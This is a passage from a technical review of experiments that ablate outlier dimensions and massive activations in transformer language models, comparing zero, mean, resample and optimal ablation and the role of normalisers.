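The terms in brackets are the same for every attended token $t$, so the softmax cancels them. The remaining middle term raises or lowers each attended token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on which token is attending. If it mainly raises the scores of a few tokens, removing the constant spreads attention more evenly, as the group observed.

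A shift in the normaliser's statistics should make attention more concentrated, but attention became less concentrated, so the shift can't be the main cause of this effect. It could still contribute to the rise in perplexity, because the group measured perplexity with the altered hidden states passing through the rest of the network.

### Zeroing at the output

The calculation is simpler after the last layer, where only the vocabulary scores remain to be computed. If $h$ is the vector that the output matrix reads, and $u_{vi}$ is the matrix's weight for token $v$ at index $i$, then the score of token $v$, ignoring any bias, is

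$$z_v=\sum_i h_i\,u_{vi}.$$

Zeroing dimension $j$ subtracts $h_j u_{vj}$ from this score. Probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the log odds between two tokens $v$ and $w$ change by $-h_j(u_{vj}-u_{wj})$. The effect on the prediction therefore depends on both the size of $h_j$ and how much the output matrix's weights for dimension $j$ differ between tokens. If every token has the same weight, zeroing the dimension has no effect, however large $h_j$ is.

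Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also dominate predictions. They zeroed each dimension $i$ in each of the last four layers $\ell$ of a model $f$ and computed

$$I(i,\ell,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[P_f(s)\,\Big\|\,P_f\big(s\mid f^{\,i}_\ell(s)=0\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is a set of $n$ inputs, $P_f(s)$ is the intact model's distribution over the vocabulary, and the second distribution comes from the ablated model. The divergence itself is

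$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} .$$

The KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' next-token distributions is zero when the two agree. If the intact model gives two candidates 70% and 30%, and the ablated model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.08 nats. If the intact model's probabilities were accurate, the divergence would equal the average increase in cross-entropy loss, so a small divergence implies a small rise in loss for a well-calibrated model.

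The experiment used 10,000 predicted distributions per model, computed on Wikipedia text. Three dimensions account for 97% of the average cosine similarity in the final layer of the smallest GPT-2, and one dimension does so alone in the final layer of XLNet. Zeroing any of these dimensions barely changed the predictions. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between how dimensions rank by contribution to cosine similarity and how they rank by effect on predictions.

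Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that rogue dimensions do not drive the behaviour of the models. This is well supported for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, but too broad as a general claim. They note that zeroing a rogue dimension often changes the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. Their plots show each dimension's share of the total influence in its layer, which ranks the dimensions but does not show how much the predictions changed overall. They also zeroed only one dimension in one layer at a time, so they could not have found an effect like that of the six dimensions in GPT-2 large.

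### XLNet in all layers and in the last

XLNet is the most useful model for comparing the two kinds of experiment, because both groups zeroed the same LayerNorm parameters. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed two dimensions in all twelve layers, which raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4, a 25-fold increase in perplexity. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed dimension 667 in the last layer, where its average value is 180, and found almost no effect.

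The dimension has next to no effect at the last layer, so XLNet's output matrix must have nearly identical weights at index 667 for all the tokens that compete for a prediction. By the formula above, when the dimension's value is 180, a difference of only 0.0006 between two tokens' weights changes their log odds by about 0.1. Training has presumably made the output matrix insensitive to this dimension, however large its value. The layers inside the network have different matrices and may depend on it heavily.

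Nobody has shown that the same dimension is vital in the middle of XLNet and useless at the end. Kovaleva's group chose its two dimensions for the damage that zeroing them does, Timkey and van Schijndel ranked theirs by contribution to cosine similarity, and neither paper compares its choice with the other's. Indirect evidence gives some reason to expect an overlap. One dimension supplies more than 90% of the average cosine similarity in each of XLNet's layers 6 to 11, and Timkey and van Schijndel observe that unusual values tend to stay at the same index from layer to layer. Dimension 667 is therefore probably very large in several layers whose output the network processes further, but that doesn't prove that zeroing it there would do harm.

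BERT-base shows the same contrast when the same two outliers are ablated both ways. Zeroing them in all twelve layers raises the loss about 22 times as much as zeroing them only in the last layer. The choice of layers can therefore produce a difference of this size, even if XLNet's two experiments involve different dimensions. Zeroing dimension 667 in every layer of XLNet, and then Kovaleva's two dimensions only in the last layer, would show whether the layers or the dimensions explain XLNet's difference, and would take about an afternoon.

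### Eight newer models without their last-layer outliers

Macocco and colleagues also zeroed dimensions only at the output, but they removed all of a model's last-layer outliers at once. They had eight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, predict the next token after the first 100 words of each of 50,000 WikiText fragments. Accuracy is the percentage of fragments for which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. Surprisal is the negative log probability of the correct token, so it has the same unit as the loss.

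| Model | Outliers zeroed | Average size of the outliers, in standard deviations above the mean | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed | Points lost | Median surprisal, intact and zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 19.2 | 1.5 and 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 17.7 | 1.4 and 3.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 11.1 | 1.2 and 2.2 |
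| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 8.7 | 1.9 and 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 7.4 | 1.5 and 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 and 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 and 2.0 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Surprisal shows much the same pattern as accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the outliers lowers the median probability of the correct token from about 25% to about 4%. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, the median hardly changes, so the accuracy results don't understate the damage there.

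Of the eight models, OPT and Gemma have the most extreme outliers but lose the least accuracy. Outlier size therefore predicts the damage poorly, at least at the output. The number of outliers seems to predict it better, since OPT and Gemma also have the fewest. The correlation between the number of outliers and the points lost is about 0.67 across all eight models, but it drops to 0.25 without those two. Llama 3 loses more accuracy with 12 dimensions zeroed than Mistral does with 28.

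A better explanation is how much the outliers contribute to the scores. Macocco and colleagues computed the part of the sum $\sum_i h_i u_{vi}$ that comes from outlier dimensions. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers add around 5 to the score of a common word such as "the", which is about as much as the other 5,084 dimensions add when the model predicts such words. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers have huge values, but their contributions sum to almost zero because either the output weights are small or the products cancel. OPT resembles XLNet in this respect.

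The same sum may explain why these results differ from those for GPT-2. If Pythia's 36 outliers contributed equally, each would add only about 0.14 to the score of "the", raising its odds against another word by 15%. Zeroing one outlier would then have little effect, while zeroing all 36 would cut the odds to less than a hundredth of their original value. The real contributions are surely unequal, but a method that removes single dimensions can still easily miss a group whose combined effect is large. At the output, this can happen without any complicated interaction between layers, because the contributions add up.

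Zeroing the outliers can't have done damage by rescaling the other dimensions, because Macocco and colleagues multiply the last-layer values directly by the output matrix, with no LayerNorm or RMSNorm after the zeroed dimensions. They also find that the final LayerNorm helps create the outliers. In Pythia-12B, 20 of the LayerNorm's 39 most extreme biases sit at outlier indices, which makes sense only if the group measured the values after that LayerNorm. The drop of 17.7 points in Qwen2.5-14B must therefore come from what the outliers themselves added to the scores. Zeroing doesn't show whether this contribution was constant or varied usefully between contexts.

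In the reverse experiment, the group kept only the outliers and zeroed everything else. OLMo 2 still predicted 7.4% of tokens correctly and Pythia 4.7%, while OPT, Gemma and Stable LM got at most 0.1%. Keeping an equal number of random dimensions instead gave an accuracy below 0.1%. Stable LM loses more accuracy than any other model when its outliers are zeroed, yet it predicts almost nothing with the outliers alone, and the group does not explain why.

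### How the dependence grows during training

EleutherAI published intermediate versions of Pythia-12B, so Macocco and colleagues could repeat the ablation at different stages of its training:

| Training step | Outliers | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
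| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1 | 35.7 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 |

The damage from ablation increases throughout training, although the number of outliers does not. At step 64,000 the model has half as many outliers as at step 5,000, but removing them lowers accuracy by three times as much. Between steps 64,000 and 143,000, the intact model improves by nearly two points while the ablated one gets slightly worse.

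BERT showed a similar delay, but its outlier dimensions stayed the same throughout training, whereas only 12 of Pythia's 42 outlier dimensions at step 5,000 are still outliers in the finished model. Pythia's last-layer outliers may therefore be more interchangeable than BERT's two, though this comparison is based on one training run of each model.

### One channel in LLaDA and one in Llama

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with nearly the same architecture. Llama predicts the next token, whereas LLaDA starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, using the words on both sides. The researchers removed the single dimension, or channel, with the largest magnitude from each model and tested both on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

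Removing channel 3848 reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 83% to 0%. When asked what 16 glasses would cost, the model only repeated the word "buy". Removing channel 291 from Llama reduced its accuracy from 83% to 79%.

Differences between the two channels probably explain much of the contrast. LLaDA's largest channel is up to five times as large as the next largest, and it stays that large at every token position through the first half of the network. It also barely changes as the model fills in its answer, and Conzelmann and colleagues think it resembles a learned constant. In Llama, the five largest channels are similar in size, and the largest is at a different index in almost every layer. Ablating the largest channel therefore removes a dominant, persistent value from LLaDA but only one of several large values from Llama.

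The drop in Llama's accuracy could be chance unless the subset was considerably larger than 100 questions, since at that size an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. The paper doesn't specify how the group removed the channels or in which layers, and it reports no comparison with removing random channels. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for LLaDA's total collapse, and a random control would hardly change how one interprets it.

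The small effect in Llama is also puzzling because Sun and colleagues made LLaMA2-7B's perplexity infinite by zeroing four massive activations. Removing a channel at every token also removes any massive activation in it. Channel 291 may not contain one. The group that removed it plots hidden-state magnitudes after normalisation, at the input to the query, key and value projections, and the largest channel there need not be the largest in the running sum. Alternatively, if the group removed the channel only at that input, any massive activation would have survived in the running sum. Recording the channel's value in the running sum before and after the removal would show which explanation is right.

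Conzelmann and colleagues write that LLaDA's fragility has no parallel in next-token models of similar size. That may be true for one channel on this benchmark, but they tested only one such model, and Dettmers and colleagues severely damaged others of similar size by ablating at most seven dimensions.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in where they zero a dimension, in how many they zero, and in whether a normaliser comes afterwards:

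| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Where | Normaliser afterwards? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (Kovaleva and colleagues) | 1 | Feed-forward outputs, all layers | Yes | Perplexity 1.2 times as high |
| GPT-2 large (Kovaleva and colleagues) | 6 | Feed-forward outputs, all layers | Yes | Over 300 times |
| XLNet (Kovaleva and colleagues) | 2 | Layer outputs, all layers | Yes | 25 times |
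| Models up to 13B (Dettmers and colleagues) | Up to 7 | Throughout the network | Yes | 7 to 11 times |
| GPT-2 and XLNet (Timkey and van Schijndel) | 1 | Final layer | No | Predictions barely change |
| Eight models, 7–14B (Macocco and colleagues) | 4 to 38 | Final layer | No | 0.2 to 19.2 points of accuracy lost |
| LLaDA-8B (Conzelmann and colleagues) | 1 | Not specified | Not specified | Accuracy falls to 0% |
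| Llama-3.1-8B (Conzelmann and colleagues) | 1 | Not specified | Not specified | 4 points of accuracy lost |

Where a dimension is ablated matters because ablating it at the output measures only its direct contribution to the vocabulary scores. Ablating it throughout the network also measures its effect through later layers. In XLNet and BERT, the effect through later layers seems to be much larger. This isn't true of every model, since Qwen2.5-14B and Stable LM lose more than a third of their accuracy from ablation at the output alone.

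The number of dimensions removed matters both at the output and inside the network, but for different reasons. At the output, the dimensions' contributions to each score add up, so many small contributions can have a large total effect. Inside the network, GPT-2 large works well without one dimension but not without six, and the damage from removing all six is several times the sum of their separate effects. The published figures would fit either explanation of the joint damage in BERT, that removing outliers changes the normaliser's statistics or that outliers compensate for one another.

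In every experiment that reports a large rise in perplexity, the zeroed dimensions pass through a normaliser and are also read by later layers. These experiments therefore can't separate the effect of shifted normalisation statistics from the effect of later layers reading the altered dimensions. The final-layer results show that serious harm can occur without a normaliser, but they don't show how much harm a normaliser causes when one is present.

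BERT and GPT-2 differ in both their training task and the position of LayerNorm, so comparing them can't show which difference makes one more fragile than the other. LLaDA and XLNet help to separate these factors. LLaDA fills in masked words but normalises before each sublayer, as Llama does. It collapses when it loses one channel, so extreme fragility doesn't require normalising afterwards. XLNet normalises afterwards but has a different training task from BERT. Losing two dimensions still damages it badly, so a masked-word objective isn't necessary either.

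The training objective may still matter. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in objective: one filled in masks and the other predicted the next token. The masked model developed more redundant early layers, as LLaDA has, but no dominant outlier, so the comparison doesn't show whether the objective produces one. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the lack of an outlier to the models' small size, citing the 6.7 billion parameters at which Dettmers and colleagues found outliers in every layer. But BERT-base, with only 110 million parameters, has outliers whose removal damages the model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

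None of these experiments varies both how many dimensions are zeroed and where they are zeroed within one next-token model. Pythia-12B would be a good candidate for such a test, because its last-layer outliers are already known and its training history is public. One could zero the outliers one at a time and in growing groups, first only after the final LayerNorm, then only before it, and then after every layer. If the damage rose sharply from the first condition to the second, the most likely cause would be the change in the final LayerNorm's statistics, because nothing else in the model differs between the two.

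## Separating lost information from shifted statistics

Zeroing a dimension throughout a network makes three changes at once. Write the value of dimension $j$ on input $x$ as

$$h_j(x)=m_j+v_j(x),$$

where $m_j$ is the average over many tokens and $v_j(x)$ is the part that varies from token to token. Zeroing removes both parts, and it changes the scale of every other coordinate at the next normaliser. An ordinary dimension has an average near zero, so zeroing it removes little except the variation. An outlier dimension's average is far from zero, so for this dimension zero is an extreme value and not a neutral one.

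How extreme it is depends on the average and the spread. If one replaces the value by a constant $a$, the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h_j-a)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(h_j)+(m_j-a)^2,$$

which is smallest when $a$ is the average. If one replaces it by the value from an unrelated token, the mean squared change is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_j)$. Sun and colleagues report that the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141. Zeroing it therefore changes it by about 2,561, setting it to its average by about 141, and borrowing a value from another text by about 199. One of the ordinary activations they list has an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so zeroing it and averaging it are the same intervention.

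### Replacing the value with its average

Mean ablation keeps a dimension's average value and removes only the variation. In BERT, an experimenter can do this by changing the same 24 parameters that zeroing changes. In each layer's output LayerNorm, the scaling factor $\gamma_j$ is set to zero and the bias $\beta_j$ to the average value that the intact model produces there. Setting only $\gamma_j$ to zero would not be enough, because the average output is $\gamma_j\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}_j]+\beta_j$, and the normalised value $\hat{x}_j$ of an outlier may average far from zero.

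If mean ablation does almost as much harm as zeroing, the model probably depends on variation in the dimension's value. If mean ablation does almost no harm, the model can work without that variation, either because later layers don't use it or because they get the same information elsewhere. This second result doesn't show whether zeroing does harm by removing the constant or by changing the normaliser's scale, because the mean restores both.

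Replacing a rogue dimension with a single average may also give some tokens an unusual value, since these dimensions often take different values at the first position and at full stops. If a dimension's values form two clusters, the average may fall between them, at a value the dimension never takes. A careful experiment would use separate averages for the first token, for punctuation and for all other tokens.

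### Zero against the average in LLaMA2

Sun's group made this comparison for massive activations, and the result is unusually clear. It intervened only once, on the hidden state where the massive activations first appear (after layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and after layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the remaining layers run as usual. The 7B model's collapse under zeroing and its recovery under averaging also occur in the 13B model:

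| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The five tasks are multiple-choice or yes/no tests on which guessing would score about 40%, so the zeroed model has lost everything they measure.

Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as "fixed but important biases". Their experiment is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the variation in these activations, but weaker evidence about why it needs their constant value. At the first token, the two massive activations account for nearly all of the hidden state's squared length. If the other 4,094 entries have a standard deviation of about 0.5, zeroing both would make those entries roughly 90 times as large after the next normalisation. That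 rescaling alone might wreck the model, even if no later weight used the massive activations directly.

The variation may also have been harmless because LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm. When two entries make up nearly the whole length of the vector and change in proportion, the normalisation cancels the change before the vector reaches any sublayer. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation is 5.5% of the average for both of the largest massive activations, as one would expect if the two rise and fall together. Normalisation would cancel much less of the variation in a dimension with a third or half of the squared length, like the dominant one in BERT's upper layers.

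### How far this carries over to outlier dimensions

The LLaMA2 result shows that a model can depend heavily on a value without using its variation. BERT may not depend on dimensions 308 and 381 in this way, because its outliers are extreme at most tokens, while massive activations occur at only a few. Sun's group also changed only one layer, whereas the BERT experiments changed all twelve.

The carry-over depends mainly on how much an outlier dimension varies. Luo and colleagues write that outlier values vary little across vectors, while Timkey and van Schijndel write that rogue dimensions have disproportionately high variance. They can both be right, because a value can vary little relative to its own average and still vary far more than other dimensions do. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the standard deviation of the largest activation is small relative to its average of 2,556.8 but nearly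 300 times that of an ordinary activation.

In BERT, the variation is large enough to matter for some purposes. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimension from the hidden states of layer 11, the cosine similarities computed from the other dimensions explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities. The dimension therefore largely determines which tokens count as similar by this measure. Puccetti and colleagues found that the correlation with token frequency at dimensions 308 and 381 reaches about 0.5, so the values are not constant. But a correlation doesn't depend on how large the variation is compared with the average, and it can't show that later layers use the variation.

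Mean ablation would probably undo part of the damage in BERT, and perhaps most of it. The published papers don't give the mean and standard deviation of dimensions 308 and 381 at each layer, so there is no good basis for a more precise guess. Collecting these would be the natural first step.

### Borrowing the value from another input

Resample ablation replaces the coordinate's value with the value it takes on another input. The network produces all of these values in normal use, so the coordinate keeps its usual average and spread, and the normaliser's statistics stay within their usual range. The replacement breaks only the connection between the coordinate's value and its token.

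In BERT, the replacement value should come from the same position in another text, because the first position has unusual values. The replacement values for all twelve layers should also come from the same token, since values from different tokens would be inconsistent across layers and add a new source of error.

Resampling is useful alongside mean ablation because it can hurt performance even when mean ablation does not. An average value gives later layers no information about the token, whereas a resampled value gives them wrong information. If a model performs normally with the average but badly with resampled values, its later layers must use the dimension's variation, although they can work without it. If resampling is harmless too, there is little reason to think that the variation affects the predictions.

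### The best constant

The average is not necessarily the least harmful constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose finding the least harmful one directly, and call the method optimal ablation. For a component set to the constant $a$ on every input, let

$$\Delta(a)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,h_j=a),\;M(x)\big)\Big],$$

which is the average difference between the predictions of the ablated model and those of the intact model $M$, above whatever the measure gives for the intact model against itself. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value of $a$ that minimises $\Delta$.

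Optimal ablation does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the input, including zero, mean and resample ablation. If a replacement $A$ is drawn at random, independently of $x$, the expected damage is the average of $\Delta(A)$ over the draws. That average can't be smaller than the minimum of $\Delta$, which optimal ablation achieves.

Li and Janson use the optimal constant $a^*$ to divide the damage into two parts, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which may make later layers compute as if the input were different, or may conflict with the other components and produce a state that never arose in training. Neither zero nor $a^*$ carries information about the input, so the difference $\Delta(0)-\Delta(a^*)$ is due entirely to spoofing. Some spoofing may remain in $\Delta(a^*)$,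 because every available value may disrupt the later layers slightly.

They measured how large this part is in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward network in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. About nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

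These are large components and the task is narrow, so the figure of nine tenths doesn't transfer to a single dimension of BERT. If anything, zero should be a worse choice for an outlier dimension, because the dimension's average is so far from zero. The ratios also suggest that resampling did nearly twice the damage of mean ablation, although medians of ratios can't strictly be divided by one another. This is roughly what the squared distances above predict if damage grows with the square of the change.

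A sweep through possible values is enough to find the best constant for one coordinate in one layer, but ablating the coordinate in all twelve layers of BERT requires adjusting twelve constants together. Li and Janson start from the averages and improve them by gradient descent, and the same method would work here.

A sweep can also include twice the coordinate's average, which is as far from the average as zero is, but in the opposite direction. If setting the coordinate to either value did equal harm, the distance from the average would seem to matter more than the absence of the value. The comparison isn't perfect, because doubling an outlier shrinks the other coordinates at the next layer normalisation, while zeroing it enlarges them.

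### Lost information and noise in attention neurons

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama make a similar distinction in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. In their working model, ablating a neuron removes what it had computed from the context and adds noise by taking the hidden state out of distribution. The harm from the lost information is the same whichever constant replaces the neuron's activation, but the noise grows with the distance between that constant and the neuron's default value. They suggest replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value, a method they call peak ablation.

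Their neurons are the numbers that self-attention produces just before its output matrix. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after they ablated a random half of these neurons:

| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Average | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
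| Values from random or generated input | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 |

The three constants give similar results because most of these neurons have values clustered around zero, which makes zero a reasonable neutral value for them. The choice of constant should matter most for the minority with off-centre or two-peaked distributions, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the rest.

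The results are consistent with the working model but test it only weakly. In RoBERTa, the difference between replacing neurons with zero and replacing them with their average is smaller than the variation between random selections of neurons. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, the order reverses and zero does slightly better than the average. Resampling does the most harm in most cases, but some of that harm may arise because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Values from ordinary text might do less harm.

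### Freezing the normaliser

The methods so far all change the inserted value. Another approach still inserts zero but holds the LayerNorm statistics fixed. One runs the intact model, records the mean and variance that each LayerNorm computes at each token, and reuses them in the ablated run, so the other 767 coordinates keep their scale. If most of the damage disappears, the shifted scale caused it. If most of it remains, later layers must be using the coordinate's own value, whether constant or varying.

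Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, used a version of this at the final LayerNorm of GPT-2 small. They studied neurons in the last feed-forward network, each of which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. For each neuron they set the activation to its average, which turns the final hidden state $x$ into $x'$, and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the measurement with the denominator held at its original value:

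$$\mathrm{LN}_{\text{frozen}}(x')=\gamma\odot\frac{x'-\mu(x')}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}+\beta .$$

The change in loss with the ordinary LayerNorm is the neuron's total effect, and the change with the frozen LayerNorm is its direct effect. Over 25,600 tokens, the two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six "entropy neurons", which have unusually large output weights, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

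The entropy neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions that GPT-2's output matrix scales to nearly zero, so they lengthen the hidden state without favouring any word. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores and makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top-ranked word. An outlier dimension whose output weights are nearly equal for all words could work the same way if a normaliser comes after it.

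This method can separate the two effects, but it would need changes for BERT's outliers. Stolfo and colleagues froze only the denominator and let the mean change. That makes little difference for a single coordinate, because zeroing a value $c$ moves the mean by only $c/768$. More importantly, they dealt with one LayerNorm at the end of the model, while BERT-base has two in each of its twelve layers. BERT's self-attention also reads the previous layer's output with no LayerNorm in between, so freezing can't prevent damage that arises in that step.

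Freezing every LayerNorm could also let errors build up that would not occur in the ordinary ablated model, because a frozen LayerNorm no longer corrects for a hidden state that has grown too large for any reason. A less drastic version would recompute the statistics from the ablated hidden state, with the outlier's original value put back for that calculation only. The LayerNorm would then still adjust to all the other changes in the hidden state.

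Together with mean ablation, a frozen run would divide the damage into three parts:

$$L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{intact}}=\underbrace{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{intact}}}_{\text{variation}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{zero, frozen}}-L_{\text{mean}}}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{zero, frozen}}}_{\text{scale}} .$$

For BERT-base with both outliers removed, the left-hand side is 2.23. The three terms on the right are unknown, and finding them would take two more runs. The division is only approximate, because the effects may interact. For example, a change of scale may do little further harm to a model that has already lost the constant, and one of the terms could be negative. The estimated shifts in scale suggest that freezing should help more after removing dimension 308 than after removing dimension 381.

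### Clipping only the vectors given to a classifier

Luo and colleagues report that zeroing the outliers, which they call clipping, doesn't hurt performance on three supervised tasks. As in their word-sense test, they clipped only copies of the hidden states, so this result doesn't contradict the BERT ablations.

For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states of its tokens in one layer to get a single vector of 768 numbers. They then clipped the outlier entries and trained a linear classifier on the result, without changing the pretrained model. They did this for every layer and reported the best one. The percentages of correct answers were:

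| Vectors given to the classifier | SST-2 | IMDB | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.9 | 86.8 | 46.2 |
| BERT, clipped | 85.4 | 86.4 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa | 88.4 | 91.5 | 46.9 |
| RoBERTa, clipped | 88.7 | 91.6 | 47.0 |

RoBERTa provides the cleanest comparison because Luo's group and Puccetti and colleagues both altered dimensions 77 and 588. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed them in every layer, which lowered scores by 26 points on SST-2 and 84 points on STS-B. When Luo's group clipped them in finished vectors and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, the STS-B score rose from 56.6 to 60.6.

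The two results are compatible because no layer of RoBERTa received a clipped vector in Luo's experiment. The layers computed the sentence's meaning with the outliers in place, and the result was available in the other 766 coordinates before the clipping. No normaliser followed the clipping, so those coordinates kept their scale. The classifier was also trained on clipped vectors from the start, so it could not have learned to depend on the missing entries. Puccetti's group, by contrast, fine-tuned its models with the outliers present and removed them afterwards.

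Luo's test is also weak at detecting lost information. Averaging over a whole sentence removes most of the differences between tokens, including any between rare and common words. The value left at the outlier index is nearly constant, and a linear classifier can use a constant only to shift the class scores. All three tasks also involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The results show that a classifier can detect sentiment from a finished vector without its outliers, but they have little bearing on whether the network could have produced that vector without them.

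### Whether a constant counts as a function

If setting dimensions 308 and 381 to their averages completely restored BERT's performance, a critic could argue that the dimensions do nothing and that zeroing them only pushed the network into a state its weights were never trained for.

The reply is that a constant on which the network relies is itself a function. The linear layers of BERT contain bias terms, which are constants, and deleting them can ruin a model although they carry no information about the input. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations in these terms, as "indispensable bias terms". The comparison is exact in one respect. If dimension $j$ always has the value $c$, then a later matrix $W$ with bias $b$ computes

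$$Wh+b=W_{-j}\,h_{-j}+\big(b+c\,W_j\big),$$

where $W_j$ is the column that reads dimension $j$, and $W_{-j}$ and $h_{-j}$ are the matrix and the hidden state without it. Zeroing the dimension is equivalent to subtracting $c\,W_j$ from the bias of every matrix that reads it. One could delete the dimension, add those amounts back to the biases, and keep the same output, as long as the skip path and the normaliser also behaved as if $c$ were present.

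The damage is meaningful because the network depends on the constant. But the network could have stored that number elsewhere, so the damage doesn't show what the dimension represents. Optimal ablation would give such a dimension an importance of zero, because the best replacement for a constant is the same constant. That score correctly measures how much information the dimension supplies, but it doesn't show whether the model would still work without it.

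Damage that comes from a shift in the normaliser's scale is likewise not automatically an artefact of the experiment. The entropy neurons act almost entirely through the scale of the final hidden state, and their effect on the model's confidence seems useful. If an outlier's size varied with the context and so adjusted the scale, the outlier would have a real function. Mean ablation would then harm the model, and freezing the normalisers at their original values would remove the harm.

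This reply, however, assumes that the network depends on this particular coordinate. If random perturbations of equal size did as much damage, there would be no reason to think the dimension has any function, constant or otherwise. Sun and colleagues don't rule this out, because their control zeroes activations of median size, which are about 10,000 times smaller than the ones they tested.

### From outcomes to conclusions

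| Outcome | What one may conclude |
|---|---|
| Mean ablation does nearly as much harm as zeroing | The model uses the variation between tokens, unless the average is itself an unusual value for many of them |
| Mean ablation does little harm, zeroing does much | The model needs the constant, the usual scale or both, and can manage without the variation |
| Mean ablation does little harm, resampling does much | Later layers read the variation but can manage without it |
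| The best constant does much less harm than zero | The difference comes from the choice of zero, not from lost information |
| Freezing the normalisers removes most of the harm | The shifted scale caused it |
| Freezing the normalisers leaves most of the harm | Later layers use the coordinate's own value |
| Random pushes of equal size do as much harm | The damage is not specific to the dimension |
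| Clipping only the classifier's input does no harm | The other coordinates contain what this classifier needs |

Neither Kovaleva and colleagues nor Puccetti and colleagues report mean, resample or optimal ablation, zeroing with frozen normalisers, or random pushes of equal size for BERT's dimensions 308 and 381. Luo's clipping experiment doesn't cover these dimensions either, because its BERT outlier is dimension 557, presumably in a different set of published weights. The published damage for 308 and 381 was measured only by zeroing, so it is compatible with every row of the table except the last, which concerns a different kind of intervention. Mean ablation would be the easiest test to add, since it needs only a new value for each of the twelve biases that the original experiment set to zero.

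## What the dimensions do, and whether the model needs them

Zeroing an outlier dimension shows that a trained model depends on it. Researchers have also used such ablations to argue that the dimensions have a particular role, such as tracking how common a word is. The evidence for that role in BERT conflicts with the evidence in most next-token models. Testing whether a model needs the dimensions at all requires retraining, because a network can depend heavily on something that a differently trained network does without.

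### Word frequency in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues tested how the outliers affect which tokens BERT predicts by masking 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and counting how often the model predicted each token. With the outliers zeroed, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare tokens less often than the intact model did. RoBERTa changed in a similar way.

This shift alone is weak evidence about what the dimensions do. A model that can't use the context does best by guessing common words, so almost any serious damage to BERT might shift its predictions the same way. A useful control would be to add noise to the hidden states until BERT's loss is as high as it is without the outliers, and check whether the noisy model favours common tokens as strongly. Puccetti and colleagues report no such control.

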